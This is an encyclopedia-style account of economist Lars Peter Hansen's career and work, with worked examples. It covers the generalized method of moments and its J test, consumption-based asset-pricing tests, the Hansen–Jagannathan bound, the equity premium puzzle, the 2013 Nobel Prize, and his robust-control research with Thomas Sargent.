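# Lars Peter Hansen: his career and his work in economics

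## From Minnesota to Chicago, and the generalized method of moments

Lars Peter Hansen (born October 26, 1952) is an American economist at the University of Chicago. He studies uncertainty, both in how economists can learn from data when they trust only part of a model and in how investors and governments act when they are unsure which model is right. In 2013 he shared the Nobel Memorial Prize in Economic Sciences with Eugene Fama and Robert Shiller for work on asset prices. His share of the prize was for the generalized method of moments (GMM), a statistical technique he introduced in a 1982 paper. Economists now use GMM far outside finance.

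### Education and first posts

Hansen earned a bachelor's degree in mathematics and political science from Utah State University in 1974. In the Nobel Prize's *Transcript from an interview with Lars Peter Hansen*, he recalls deciding by his third year there that economics would let him combine his interests in social problems and in mathematics and statistics. He chose the University of Minnesota for his doctorate over places like Chicago on very little information. In a dinner speech, the University of Chicago's *A Tribute to Tom Sargent and Chris Sims* (2011), he admitted that he made the choice "in complete ignorance of who Chris and Tom were". Christopher Sims and Thomas Sargent were macroeconomists, who study the economy as a whole, and would share the Nobel prize in 2011. Hansen worked as a research assistant to Sims and then to Sargent. Sims supervised his thesis, on markets for exhaustible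 resources. Sargent sat on the thesis committee and co-wrote one of Hansen's first publications with him.

Hansen was then Sims's assistant on "Macroeconomics and Reality", a 1977 lecture in which Sims challenged the econometric practice of the day. Sims proposed replacing it with vector autoregressions, which track how several economic series move together over time while imposing few assumptions in advance. He gave little praise. In *Hansen’s Reflection in Memoriam of Christopher A. Sims*, Hansen (2026) calls him "one of my most severe critics" and recalls that Sims's criticism more than once made him rethink important parts of his research.

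Hansen received his PhD in 1978 and moved to Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, where he was an assistant professor until 1980 and then an associate professor. In 1981 he joined the University of Chicago, where he has stayed. Hansen's *Curriculum Vitae* (2024) lists professorships there in statistics and finance as well as his distinguished service chair.

### Estimating part of a model

Econometrics is the branch of economics that uses statistics to measure economic relationships and test theories against data. A theory usually includes numbers whose values it doesn't specify, such as how strongly investors dislike risk or how far demand falls when a price rises. Economists call these numbers parameters and estimate them from data. One standard method, maximum likelihood, is to choose the parameter values under which the observed data would have been most probable. To compute that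 probability, an economist needs a complete model, with a probability distribution for all the data at once.

In the 1970s the new assumption of rational expectations made complete models harder to write. Under this assumption, the people in an economic model hold the probabilities that the model implies. Hansen explained in *Interview with Lars Peter Hansen* (Clement 2015) that the assumption is attractive because economists no longer have to specify people's beliefs arbitrarily. But those beliefs now depend on everything else in the model. An investor's forecast of a dividend, for example, depends on how profits, interest rates and technology evolve, and on which of these the investor can see. To use maximum likelihood, economists have to specify all of this, and a mistake anywhere in the model can spoil the estimate of the parameter they want to study, even if the mistake is in a part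 that doesn't interest them.

Rational expectations also offers a way around the difficulty. If people's probabilities are correct, nothing they knew when they made a forecast can predict its error, because they would already have used that information. So the forecast error, multiplied by any variable known at the time, must average to zero. This holds whatever the rest of the economy looks like, and the economist needs to observe only some of what the forecasters knew. Hansen told Clement that the aim was to "do something without having to do everything simultaneously".

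At the outset of *Large Sample Properties of Generalized Method of Moments Estimators*, Hansen (1982) stated that his estimators would not be the most precise possible in large samples in the applications he had in mind. A researcher who uses them gives up some precision in exchange for not having to specify every feature of the data.

Hansen had sent the first version to the journal *Econometrica* in March 1979, within about a year of his doctorate. According to Clement, the journal rejected that draft, which pushed Hansen to refine and generalize the argument. He finished the last revision in July 1981, and the paper appeared a year later. It gave special thanks to Sims for his part in its formulation, and Hansen also credits lectures that Sims gave at Minnesota. *Econometrica* left out many of the proofs. Three decades later, Hansen (2012) published *Proofs for Large Sample Properties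 of Generalized Method of Moments Estimators*, which supplied the missing proofs on whether the estimates converge to the true values.

Economists were already using the results by 1982. Hansen and Robert Hodrick had applied them in a 1980 article on forward exchange rates, the prices at which traders agree today to swap currencies later, and several other economists had drawn on drafts of the paper. Wider acceptance took longer because the paper was abstract and mathematically hard, and Hansen thinks the empirical applications helped it catch on. Hall (2015) notes in *Econometricians Have Their Moments* that the 2013 prize announcement ranked it among the most influential papers in econometrics.

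### How the method works

The starting point is a moment condition, a statement that some function of the data and the unknown parameters averages to zero when the parameters are at their true values:

E[f(x, b)] = 0

Here x stands for the data, b for the parameters, and E for the average over all possible outcomes, weighted by their true probabilities. If b is the mean of x, then f is x − b. For a forecast, f is the forecast error times a variable known when the forecast was made.

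Another common case involves an instrument. Suppose an economist wants to know how the price of wheat affects the quantity people buy. Price and demand affect each other, so a simple comparison of the two is misleading. The economist can use harvest weather as an instrument because it affects the price but has no other link to how much wheat people want. The unexplained part of demand, multiplied by the weather, should then average to zero.

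Maximum likelihood is also a case of GMM, because the slope of the log-likelihood averages to zero at the true parameters. In *Generalized Method of Moments and Empirical Likelihood*, Imbens describes GMM as a framework that covers almost all common estimation methods.

Nobody observes the true average, so the economist replaces it with the average over the T observations in the sample:

g(b) = (1/T) Σ f(xₜ, b)

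With as many conditions as parameters, it is usually possible to find a b that makes every element of g(b) exactly zero. Statisticians had long done this under the name "method of moments", matching the average of a variable, of its square and so on to the formulas that a model gives for them. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare explain what "generalized" adds: f can take other forms, and there can be more conditions than parameters. In that case no single b will normally satisfy every condition in the sample, even if the theory is perfectly true, because chance pushes each average a little away from zero. Hansen's estimator is the b that brings them jointly as close to zero as possible, by minimizing

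g(b)′ W g(b)

where W is a matrix of weights. If W is the identity matrix, this is just the sum of the squared averages.

Hansen proved that the estimate converges to the true b as the sample grows, for a wide range of choices of W. He required the data to be stationary, meaning that the same probability law governs every period, and ergodic, meaning that averages over time approach the true averages. The conditions must also single out one value of b.

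The choice of W does affect precision. Some conditions are noisier than others, and some largely repeat one another. The matrix that records this is the long-run covariance matrix S, which adds up the covariances of the moment functions within each period and between periods:

S = Σⱼ E[fₜ fₜ₋ⱼ′], over all positive and negative j

The best W is the inverse of S, which gives little weight to noisy conditions and avoids counting the same information twice. Let D be the matrix of average slopes of the conditions with respect to the parameters. With W = S⁻¹, the covariance matrix of the estimates in large samples is (D′S⁻¹D)⁻¹ divided by T. Hansen showed that any other weighting of the same conditions gives this matrix plus a positive semidefinite one, so none estimates any parameter more precisely.

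The covariances between periods are essential for economic forecasts. If a three-month forecast is made every month, a surprise in late March upsets the forecasts made at the start of January, February and March, so errors one and two months apart are correlated, and S has to include those two lags. An older remedy, generalized least squares, first transforms the data to remove the correlation by mixing observations from different dates. A forecast error is unrelated to what people knew when they made the forecast, but it may well be related to what they learned a month later, and the transformation brings the two together. The estimate can then settle on the wrong value however much data there is. Hansen instead left the data untransformed and accounted for the correlation in S.

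One practical obstacle remains: computing S requires b, which is the thing to estimate. Hansen's solution has two steps. The economist first minimizes with some simple W, such as the identity matrix, and gets an estimate that is sound but not the most precise. That estimate makes it possible to calculate f for every observation, and from those values to estimate S. In the second step the economist minimizes again with the inverse of the estimated S as the weights. (Even estimating S takes some care. Hansen pointed out that adding up a few estimated lags can produce a matrix that implies negative variances, and that estimators from the frequency analysis of time series avoid this.)

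The second step also yields a test of the theory. Call the final estimate b̂ and compute

J = T g(b̂)′ S⁻¹ g(b̂)

Suppose there are r conditions and q parameters. Estimation sets q combinations of the sample averages to zero. The other r − q combinations are not forced to zero, but they should be close to it if the theory is true. J measures how large they are relative to the noise. If all the conditions hold, then in large samples J follows a chi-squared distribution with r − q degrees of freedom. A value above that distribution's usual cutoff is evidence that the conditions are not all true. Economists call this the overidentification test, or J test. It can't be used when there are exactly as many conditions as parameters, because J is then zero whatever the data.

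### A small example

In an invented example, a theory implies that two independent series, x and y, have the same mean, m. Each series has 100 independent observations. The first has a sample mean of 10.0 and a variance of 4, and the second has a sample mean of 10.3 and a variance of 1. The theory gives two conditions, E[x − m] = 0 and E[y − m] = 0, but only one parameter to estimate.

Since the series are independent and no observation depends on earlier ones, S has just the two variances on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Its inverse gives the conditions weights of 1/4 and 1, and the estimate is

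m = (10.0/4 + 10.3/1) / (1/4 + 1) = 12.8/1.25 = 10.24

which lies much nearer to the steadier series. A plain average would have given 10.15. The standard errors show what the weighting buys. For the plain average the standard error is about 0.112, which is worse than the 0.100 from throwing the first series away and using only the second. With the GMM weights it is about 0.089. The noisy series does help, provided it does not count for too much.

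The estimate misses the first sample mean by 0.24 and the second by 0.06, so

J = 100 × (0.24²/4 + 0.06²/1) = 1.8

Two conditions and one parameter leave one degree of freedom, so the 5% cutoff is 3.84. A gap of 0.3 between the sample means is therefore compatible with a shared mean. If the second sample mean had been 10.5, the estimate would have been 10.4, J would have been 100 × (0.4²/4 + 0.1²/1) = 5.0, and the economist would have rejected the shared mean.

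Even in this simple case, a J of 5.0 does not show which series is out of line. J would also stay the same if the same recording error had raised both series by two units, because the test detects only disagreement among the conditions.

### Sargan's earlier work

Much of this was not new in 1982. The British econometrician Denis Sargan had published on the same problem in 1958 and 1959. In the earlier paper, he considered cases with more instruments than the method needs and worked out how to choose among them. Arellano (2001), in *Sargan's Instrumental Variable Estimation and GMM*, surveys Sargan's work on efficient use of the instruments, tests for too many and too few restrictions, and errors correlated over time. The survey's published version, *Sargan's Instrumental Variables Estimation and the Generalized Method of Moments* (2002), also reviews his results for models nonlinear in their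 parameters. An economist with a linear equation, uncorrelated errors and more instruments than necessary could have used Sargan's methods to estimate and test the equation more than twenty years before GMM was named.

In the 1982 paper, Hansen wrote that he was following Sargan in setting combinations of the conditions to zero. He presented the J test as an extension of Sargan's test and of an older test for minimum chi-square estimators, which he credited to Thomas Ferguson. In 2015 he again named Sargan's work as an important antecedent. He claimed only that his own paper established how these estimators behave in settings that nobody had examined before.

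But those conditions were the ones that mattered for the economics of the time. Sargan had handled correlated errors by assuming that they followed a simple pattern and filtering it out before estimation, but filtering can fail when forecasts overlap. The nonlinear methods of the 1970s, by Takeshi Amemiya and others, assumed that errors were independent from one period to the next. Hansen allowed errors to be correlated over time and their variance to change with circumstances, without requiring the economist to specify the form of either. He also dropped the requirement that a moment condition be an error times an instrument, which brought least squares and some versions of maximum likelihood under the same theorems. The claim that GMM was not new is fair for the linear case and the idea of the test, but not for the general theory. Without that theory, the rational expectations models of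 the 1980s would have had no reliable standard errors. Many econometricians credit both men for the test by calling it the Sargan–Hansen test.

### Small samples and weak instruments

The method's best-known weakness is its performance in small samples. The 1982 paper's title refers to large-sample properties, and all the results above describe what happens as T grows without limit. A macroeconomist with forty years of quarterly data has 160 observations. The two-step procedure must use these to estimate S as well as b, and with ten conditions S has 55 separate entries even before any lags are included. The usual standard errors are calculated as if S were known, so they tend to be too small.

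Instruments that carry little information cause more serious problems. If harvest weather barely moves the price of wheat, the weather condition comes close to holding for almost any assumed effect of price on demand. D is then close to zero, and the function to be minimized is nearly flat, so the location of its lowest point depends on chance. The bell-shaped distribution that justifies the standard errors then approximates the estimate's true distribution poorly, even in samples that look large enough.

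Rational expectations models can easily lead to both problems at once. Any variable that people knew at the time of the forecast is a legitimate instrument, so an economist can add conditions almost without end, and most will provide little information about the parameters. In a footnote, Hansen passed on a warning from Sargan and Amemiya against using too many conditions, because of how the estimates behave in small samples. Later theory supported this warning. In *GMM with Many Moment Conditions*, Han and Phillips (2006) let the number of possibly weak conditions grow with the sample and showed that the estimate can converge to the wrong value as both increase.

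Econometricians have proposed several remedies. Alonso-Borrego and Arellano (1996), in *Symmetrically Normalized Instrumental-Variable Estimation Using Panel Data*, studied a variant of GMM whose results do not depend on which variable the economist writes on the left of the equation. It matches ordinary GMM in large samples and tends to have less bias in small ones. Others include Frank Windmeijer's correction for the standard errors of two-step GMM, a test by James Stock and Motohiro Yogo for weak instruments, and tests by Marcelo Moreira that keep their stated error rate however weak the instruments are (all cited in the *User's Guide* to EViews, a statistics package). Empirical likelihood, the other subject of Imbens's article, reweights the observations so that all the conditions hold exactly in the sample. Hansen himself studied the extreme case, in which the conditions cannot pin down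 the parameters, in *Underidentification?* (Arellano, Hansen and Sentana, 2009).

These repairs make the reported uncertainty more accurate, but they cannot add information that the instruments lack. When instruments are weak, a test that has the correct error rate will often fail to reject a very wide range of parameter values. The economist then has to find better instruments or assume more about the economy.

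## Tests of asset-pricing models and the 2013 Nobel Prize

### Forward exchange rates

In their 1980 article, Hansen and Hodrick tested whether a currency's forward rate is the market's best forecast of the spot rate (the price for immediate delivery) on the day the forward contract matures. If it is, nothing traders knew when they signed the contract should help predict the gap between the two rates. Because the forecast errors overlapped, Hansen and Hodrick used ordinary least squares with corrected standard errors, as Hansen (2013) recalled in his Nobel lecture, *Uncertainty Outside and Inside Economic Models*.

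Hansen and Hodrick rejected the hypothesis for several currencies, using data from the 1920s and 1970s. Traders might have made systematic mistakes, or they might have demanded compensation for bearing currency risk, which would make the forward rate differ from their forecast even if the forecast was good. To separate these explanations, an economist needs a theory of how much compensation investors require.

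### Consumption and asset returns

In the theory that Hansen tested, investors value assets for the future consumption those assets can buy. Suppose a person's satisfaction from consuming C is C^(1−γ)/(1−γ). An extra unit of consumption is then worth C^(−γ), which falls as C rises. The parameter γ measures aversion to risk. When γ is higher, the value of extra consumption falls faster, so a loss hurts more compared with a gain of the same size. A second parameter, β, measures patience and is usually slightly below one.

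Someone who gives up one unit of consumption today loses C^(−γ). If they put it in an asset with gross return R (1.05 for a gain of 5%), they get R units next period, each worth βC′^(−γ), where C′ is consumption next period. If the expected gain were larger than the loss, they would buy more of the asset, and if it were smaller they would sell. At the best choice the two are equal:

C^(−γ) = E[β C′^(−γ) R]

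Here E is the average given what the investor knows today. Dividing both sides by C^(−γ) gives

E[β (C′/C)^(−γ) R] = 1

The difference between β(C′/C)^(−γ)R and 1 is a pricing error. Like any forecast error under rational expectations, it averages to zero when multiplied by a variable z known today:

E[(β (C′/C)^(−γ) R − 1) z] = 0

This is a moment condition with unknown parameters β and γ, and it holds no matter what determines wages, production or the supply of assets.

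Hansen and Singleton (1982), in *Generalized Instrumental Variables Estimation of Nonlinear Rational Expectations Models*, used such conditions to estimate β and γ without solving for the rest of the economy. They used monthly U.S. data from February 1959 to December 1978. They measured consumption per person in two ways, as nondurable goods alone and as nondurable goods plus services. For returns, they used two stock market averages, one weighting companies equally and the other by market value. The instruments were a constant and past values of the return and consumption growth, going back one, two, four or six months.

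In January 1984 Hansen and Singleton published a two-page correction to their results. QuantEcon's *Estimating Euler Equations by Generalized Method of Moments*, an online lecture that reproduces part of the study, lists the corrected figures for nondurable goods and the value-weighted return (standard errors in parentheses):

| Months of past values | Moment conditions | γ | β | J | Degrees of freedom | p-value |
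|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1.20 (0.78) | 0.9976 (0.0027) | 1.46 | 1 | 0.23 |
| 2 | 5 | 0.58 (0.71) | 0.9975 (0.0027) | 5.82 | 3 | 0.12 |
| 4 | 9 | 0.66 (0.69) | 0.9978 (0.0027) | 7.92 | 7 | 0.34 |
| 6 | 13 | 0.96 (0.64) | 0.9985 (0.0027) | 10.52 | 11 | 0.48 |

None of these J tests rejects the model at the 5% level. The estimates of β are precise and imply that people discount the future by two or three percent a year. The estimates of γ are close to one, which implies mild risk aversion, but they are so imprecise that zero lies within two standard errors of each. When QuantEcon repeated the exercise with slightly different stock data, it estimated γ at between 0.54 and 1.20 and again did not reject the model.

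A single asset is an easy test, however, because β can adjust until the average return fits. With two assets that have different average returns, the same β and γ have to fit both. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, the 1982 study used a stock index and Treasury bonds, and the J test rejected the model.

In 1983, Hansen and Singleton found a sharper version of the problem by also assuming that consumption growth and returns are jointly lognormal, meaning that their logarithms follow a joint normal distribution. Under this assumption, the predictable part of every asset's log return is γ times the predictable part of consumption growth, plus a constant. Subtracting one asset's log return from another's removes the consumption term, so nothing known in advance should predict the difference. This holds for any β and γ, however badly statisticians measure consumption. As QuantEcon's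 *Stochastic Consumption, Risk Aversion, and the Temporal Behavior of Asset Returns* recounts, Hansen and Singleton found little evidence against the model with the value-weighted return alone, but strongly rejected it with several stock returns. In his lecture, Hansen called himself and Singleton "bearers of bad news".

Critics doubted that the method could do even this much. *Deep Structural Excavation*, a critique of Hansen and Singleton's approach, argued that an economist can't really leave the rest of the economy unspecified. If people's tastes shift in ways the economist doesn't observe, the shifts end up in the pricing error, and past returns and consumption may no longer be valid instruments. *Testing Asset Pricing Models with Euler Equations* (1995), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, used simulated data to show that in a plausible consumption model GMM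 can barely identify the parameters and gives severely biased estimates.

The estimates in QuantEcon's own simulations are much better, centering near the true values. But the simulations make consumption growth fairly predictable by design, and their returns vary only slightly more than half as much as real stock returns did. Both features make γ easier to estimate. The bias is a good reason to distrust the estimates of γ near one. It casts less doubt on the 1983 result on differences between returns, which doesn't depend on γ.

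### The Hansen–Jagannathan bound

When a J test rejects a model, it gives little idea of what a better one would look like. Hansen therefore also used asset prices to find out what properties any successful model must have.

The quantity β(C′/C)^(−γ) is one example of a stochastic discount factor, which economists usually write as m. They multiply each possible future payoff by m and take the average to get today's price:

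price = E[m × payoff]

Suppose a good year and a bad year are equally likely, and m is 0.90 in the good year and 1.06 in the bad one. A claim to $100 in the good year costs half of 0.90 × 100, or $45. A claim to $100 in the bad year costs $53. Both pay $50 on average, but investors will pay more for money that arrives when they are short of it. Hansen and Scott Richard introduced the concept in 1987, drawing on results by Stephen Ross and by Michael Harrison and David Kreps that showed how asset prices must be related if nobody can make a riskless profit from nothing.

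Many different m's can fit the same prices. In 1991 Hansen and Ravi Jagannathan worked out how variable m must be at the least. Let Rᵉ be an asset's excess return, its return minus the interest rate on a safe asset. An investor can borrow at the safe rate to buy the asset, so the excess return costs nothing today and E[m Rᵉ] = 0. Writing σ for standard deviation and ρ for the correlation between m and Rᵉ, this becomes

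E[m] E[Rᵉ] + ρ σ(m) σ(Rᵉ) = 0

A correlation can't be below −1, so

σ(m)/E[m] ≥ E[Rᵉ]/σ(Rᵉ)

The right-hand side is the asset's Sharpe ratio, its average excess return per unit of volatility. The inequality must hold for every asset and portfolio, so the highest Sharpe ratio sets the limit. Robert Shiller had derived a first bound of this kind in 1982, and Hansen had tightened it in a published comment. Hansen and Jagannathan went further by finding the lowest possible standard deviation of m for each possible mean. They also used the fact that m must be positive.

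### The equity premium puzzle

Suppose stocks earn 8% a year more than safe assets on average, with a volatility of 20%. Their Sharpe ratio is 0.4, so the standard deviation of m must be at least 40% of its mean. In the consumption model, the ratio of m's standard deviation to its mean is approximately γ times the volatility of consumption growth. If consumption growth has a standard deviation of 2% a year, γ has to be at least about 20.

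A γ of 20 is a low estimate because it would be enough only if stock returns and consumption growth were perfectly correlated. With a correlation of 0.2, γ would have to be about 100.

A person with γ = 20 would give up about 17% of their consumption to avoid an even chance of gaining or losing 20%. With γ = 1, they would give up about 2%. Few economists believe that ordinary investors are so cautious. A high γ also implies unrealistically high interest rates. People who dislike unequal consumption over time this much would want to borrow against a richer future, and if consumption grows by 2% a year, the safe real interest rate would have to be above 30% to stop them.

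Rajnish Mehra and Edward Prescott named this the equity premium puzzle in 1985. QuantEcon treats Hansen and Singleton's 1983 findings as an earlier discovery of it. Hansen considers the name too narrow because the model also fails to explain differences in returns across many other securities.

Most attempts to fix the consumption-based model change its assumptions about how investors feel about risk or what risks they face. John Campbell and John Cochrane (1999) assumed that people compare their consumption with the level they are used to. In a recession, consumption falls close to that level, so investors become very averse to risk and demand high returns on stocks. Hansen points out that this approach still requires extreme risk aversion in bad times, though not in good ones. Other economists added rare disasters, trading costs, or people who own no stocks.

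Ravi Bansal and Amir Yaron proposed the long-run risk model in 2004. In it, expected consumption growth drifts slowly up and down, and its volatility varies too. The model also separates investors' dislike of risk from their willingness to shift consumption over time. With these preferences, bad news about growth many years ahead matters to investors today, so stocks can carry a large premium with risk aversion (γ) around 10.

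The objection is that the drift's existence is hard to check. In Bansal and Yaron's calibration, half of a shock to expected growth remains after nearly three years, yet the drift accounts for less than 5% of the monthly variance of consumption growth. Economists need a very long record to detect something so small and slow. In *Consumption Strikes Back* (2005), Hansen, Heaton and Li studied this measurement problem and explored how much the answers depend on the statistical model of consumption and company cash flows. A second difficulty is that the model assumes investors know the drift exactly, although economists with decades of data can hardly detect it.

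### The 2013 prize

On October 14, 2013, the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences awarded the economics prize to Fama, Hansen and Shiller "for their empirical analysis of asset prices". According to the Academy's *The Prize in Economic Sciences 2013* (2013), nobody can predict stock and bond prices over the next few days or weeks, but it is quite possible to foresee their broad course over three to five years.

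The committee honored Fama, Hansen's colleague at Chicago, for the evidence on asset prices over short horizons. Starting in the 1960s, he and his collaborators showed that prices absorb news very quickly, leaving traders little to exploit. According to VoxEU, a site for economists' writing on research, Fama also led the development of Chicago's database of stock prices. Hansen and Singleton took their data on returns from this database.

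Shiller, of Yale University, received his share for work on longer horizons. In the early 1980s he found that stock prices fluctuate far more than the dividends they are supposed to forecast. When prices are high relative to dividends, later returns tend to be low. Hansen received his share for GMM and for "applying it in a sequence of studies" of asset prices, in the committee's words, as quoted on his website.

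Fama and Shiller disagree about why long-run returns are predictable. Shiller thinks high prices often mean that investors have become too optimistic, and that returns are low afterward because prices fall back. Fama thinks the return investors require may change. In a recession they are less willing to bear risk, so prices drop until stocks offer a higher expected return. He also stressed that any test of market efficiency also tests some model of required returns, so when the test fails, the model could be wrong.

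In terms of the pricing formula, price = E[m × payoff], Fama holds that m varies over time and investors' probabilities are right, while Shiller holds that the probabilities in E are wrong. Economists can't tell from price data alone who is right, because a suitable change in m has the same effect on prices as a change in the probabilities. Hansen answered in his lecture that "empirical puzzles are only well defined within the context of a model". The equity premium, for example, is a puzzle for consumption models with a low γ and rational expectations. An economist can remove the puzzle by changing either assumption, but then has to defend the change with other evidence.

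Many commentators noticed that the committee had honored economists with opposing views. INOMICS (2013), a site for economists, quoted one reaction, that the award suggests "there really isn't a settled doctrine" in finance. The economist Tyler Cowen, whose comments Healthcare Economist reposted, thought that with Shiller included "the committee covered all the bases".

The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences acknowledged that the findings might seem contradictory, but justified honoring them together because they concern different horizons. Simple arithmetic supports this. If expected stock returns are five percentage points a year above normal, the difference is about 0.02% per trading day, too small to detect in daily prices that typically move by more than 1%. Over five years it adds up to 25 points, against a volatility of about 45. That is enough to show up in long records, though it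 leaves plenty of room for argument. The critics were right that the laureates hold opposed explanations, but the committee gave the prize for the facts they established, which are compatible.

### Inferring investors' beliefs

Hansen's early tests assumed rational expectations, so when a model failed he couldn't tell whether its account of preferences or of beliefs was wrong. In two articles from 2020 and 2024, Xiaohong Chen, Lars Peter Hansen and Peter Hansen kept the moment conditions but dropped that assumption. The conditions now have to hold under the probabilities investors have in mind, which may differ from those that generate the data.

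Let N be the ratio of investors' probability for an outcome to its true probability. The pricing condition becomes

E[N m R] = 1

with E still calculated from the true probabilities. Rational expectations is the special case in which N always equals 1. Without it, a great many N's usually satisfy the conditions, so the authors limit how far beliefs can stray. One measure they use is relative entropy, E[N log N], which is zero when beliefs are correct and grows as they move away from the truth.

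The economist first chooses a model for m and finds the smallest relative entropy at which all the conditions can hold. The economist then sets a limit somewhat above this minimum and searches all the beliefs within it for the highest and lowest forecasts of, for example, economic growth. The resulting range of possible beliefs widens as the limit rises. Surveys of investors can narrow it, because their answers supply further conditions. The 2024 article deals with models that fail badly under rational expectations, and constructs confidence sets that allow for sampling error in these ranges.

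In the earlier stock market figures, the average premium is 8% and the volatility is 20%. If investors don't mind risk at all and returns follow a normal distribution, stocks can earn this premium only if investors wrongly expect none. The relative entropy of this belief is 0.4²/2, or 0.08 a year. The belief could produce the same premium as a γ of 20, yet investors would need about 25 years of returns to discover their mistake, because only then would the average typically lie two standard errors above what they expected.

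The choice of m remains a weak point. An economist who assumes too little risk aversion will mistake caution for pessimism. Asking people directly about their beliefs in surveys helps, but those who expect losses and those who only fear them may give similar answers.

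## Work with Thomas Sargent on decisions when models may be wrong

Investors' probabilities may differ from the true ones for many reasons. One reason, which Hansen has studied with Thomas Sargent since the 1990s, is that investors and governments may not fully trust their models of the economy. They then choose cautiously, so that they do tolerably well even if their models are wrong.

### From rational expectations to robust control

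Hansen and Sargent began by using rational expectations. Their 1980 article, *Formulating and Estimating Dynamic Linear Rational Expectations Models*, studied decisions that depend on forecasts far into the future. A firm that finds it expensive to hire and fire, for example, has to forecast wages for years ahead before deciding how many workers to hire today. Under rational expectations, its forecasts match how wages actually change, so the parameters that describe wages also appear in the equation for hiring. Hansen and Sargent derived these links between equations and showed how to use them to estimate and test the model.

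Hansen traces his later doubts to the tests with Singleton. He told Clement that they had meant to estimate a few parameters for use in larger models but ended up exposing the models' failures. Those models assumed that investors were completely confident in their probabilities, while the economists who built them disagreed about which model was right. In his Nobel lecture, Hansen distinguished the economists' doubts, which he called uncertainty outside the model, from those of the investors, firms and policymakers it describes, which he called uncertainty inside the model. He wanted the people in the model to struggle with some of the same problems as the economists.

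Sargent has a related complaint about rational expectations. He called it a "communism of statistical models" because everyone shares the model builder's model, according to *Rational Expectations, World Models, and the Future of AI* (2026), NTU Singapore's summary of his keynote at an AI conference in Shanghai. He added that such models make claims about events that nobody could learn about from the data. He also compared a rational expectations equilibrium to a world model (an AI system's learned representation of its environment) that all agents share.

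Hansen and Sargent took their tools from control engineering. Since the 1970s, control engineers had looked for designs that tolerate errors in the model, such as an autopilot that still works if the real aircraft behaves somewhat differently from the simplified model used to design it. Their methods suited Hansen and Sargent because both groups worked with linear equations and quadratic objectives. In such problems, someone who trusts the model acts on the forecast alone and ignores how uncertain it is, while someone who doubts the model also has to consider how much harm an error could do.

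Hansen and Sargent set out the theory in their book *Robustness*, which Princeton University Press released in late 2007. Their *Uncertainty within Economic Models* (2014) collects articles that apply it to finance and the wider economy. Hansen's website also lists a joint article from 2023 on how the approach relates to decision theory and statistics.

### Risk, ambiguity and misspecification

Someone who bets on a fair die faces risk, because they know the odds but not the outcome. Economists often treat all uncertainty as risk, and a thought experiment that Daniel Ellsberg published in 1961 shows why that may be a mistake.

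An urn holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, and many of them would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No single set of probabilities justifies both choices, because the first implies that red is more likely than black and the second implies the opposite. The choices also violate what the statistician Leonard Savage called the sure-thing principle, by which adding yellow to both bets should not change which is better, because it changes them in the same way.

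People who choose this way dislike ambiguity. They know the urn holds between zero and sixty black balls, which gives 61 possible models, but they don't know which is right. Misspecification means that all 61 models are wrong, perhaps because someone slipped in a few green balls or because the person drawing can see the colors. Formenti (2026), in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification*, takes this division into risk, ambiguity and misspecification from a 2016 article by Hansen and the decision theorist Massimo Marinacci. Economists forecasting growth over the next thirty years face all three.

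### The robust decision rule

Suppose a decision maker has one model, the benchmark, and doubts it. Let U be the utility of an action's outcome. N is now the ratio of an outcome's probability under some alternative model to its probability under the benchmark, and E averages with the benchmark's probabilities, since the decision maker doesn't know the true ones. The robust value of an action is

min over N of { E[N U] + θ E[N log N] }

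and the decision maker chooses the action for which this value is highest. The first term is expected utility under the alternative model. The second, θ times relative entropy, is a penalty that keeps the search for a bad case from straying too far. A low θ makes the penalty small and allows very pessimistic alternatives, so it represents strong doubt.

At the minimum, moving a little probability from one outcome to another can't lower the total any further. This requires U + θ log N to be the same for every outcome, and therefore

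N = exp(−U/θ) / E[exp(−U/θ)]

The denominator makes the new probabilities add up to one. Outcomes with low utility become more likely and outcomes with high utility less likely, in proportion to exp(−U/θ). In a lecture that the Becker Friedman Institute, a research center at Chicago, wrote up for its website, Hansen described this as exponential tilting toward bad outcomes. Putting N back into the first formula gives the robust value directly:

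−θ log E[exp(−U/θ)]

For example, a gamble gives utility 0 or 10 with equal odds, and a safe option gives 4.5. The gamble's expected utility is 5, so someone who trusts the odds takes it. With θ = 10, the bad outcome gets a weight of exp(0) = 1 and the good one exp(−1) = 0.37. The worst-case chance of the bad outcome is 1/1.37, about 0.73. Expected utility under those odds is 2.7, and the entropy penalty adds 1.1. The gamble's robust value is 3.8, less than 4.5, so someone who doubts the odds this much takes the safe option.

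| θ | Worst-case chance of the bad outcome | Robust value of the gamble | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | above 0.99 | 0.7 | Safe option |
| 10 | 0.73 | 3.8 | Safe option |
| 25 | 0.60 | 4.5 | About equal |
| 100 | 0.52 | 4.9 | Gamble |

As θ grows, the worst case approaches the benchmark and the rule returns to expected utility.

The worst case, in which the bad outcome has a 73% chance, helps find where a decision is fragile, and the decision maker doesn't have to believe it. But an economist would write the same last formula for someone who trusts the odds and is more averse to risk, so a single choice isn't enough to tell whether caution comes from doubt about the odds or from risk aversion. The two explanations imply different choices when some odds are beyond dispute. If a fair coin decides the gamble, a person who only fears bad models has no reason to value it at less than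 5.

### Doubt as a source of risk premiums

The same tilt affects asset prices. Suppose the person in the example holds the gamble, values an extra dollar equally in either outcome, and doesn't discount the future. A small claim that pays $100 in the good outcome is worth $50 under the benchmark. They will pay only about $27 for it, because they price it at the worst-case odds. An economist who assumes the person trusts the benchmark will conclude that they are very averse to risk. Hansen and Sargent think that large parts of what economists call market prices of risk are prices of model uncertainty.

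Doubt can therefore take the place of a high γ. In the equity premium example, where γ had to be at least about 20, an investor with γ = 1 can produce the same Sharpe ratio by pricing assets as if average consumption growth were about 0.76 percentage points a year below their best estimate. That accounts for 0.38 of the ratio of 0.4, and ordinary risk aversion supplies the other 0.02. Doubt also avoids the absurdly high interest rates that come with a high γ. People who fear slow growth want to save, which pushes the safe rate down. (Like the γ of 20, the figure of 0.76 assumes a perfect correlation between stock returns and consumption growth.)

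A constant amount of pessimism would explain a high average premium but not why it changes. In *Macroeconomic Uncertainty Prices when Beliefs are Tenuous* (2019), Hansen and Sargent therefore studied an investor who is unsure how large changes in growth are and how long they last. The investor fears that low growth will persist and that high growth will soon fall back. The worst case therefore changes with the state of the economy, and so do the premiums. In the lecture at Chicago, Hansen showed estimates in which the premium for uncertainty rises in bad economic times, as it seems to in financial markets.

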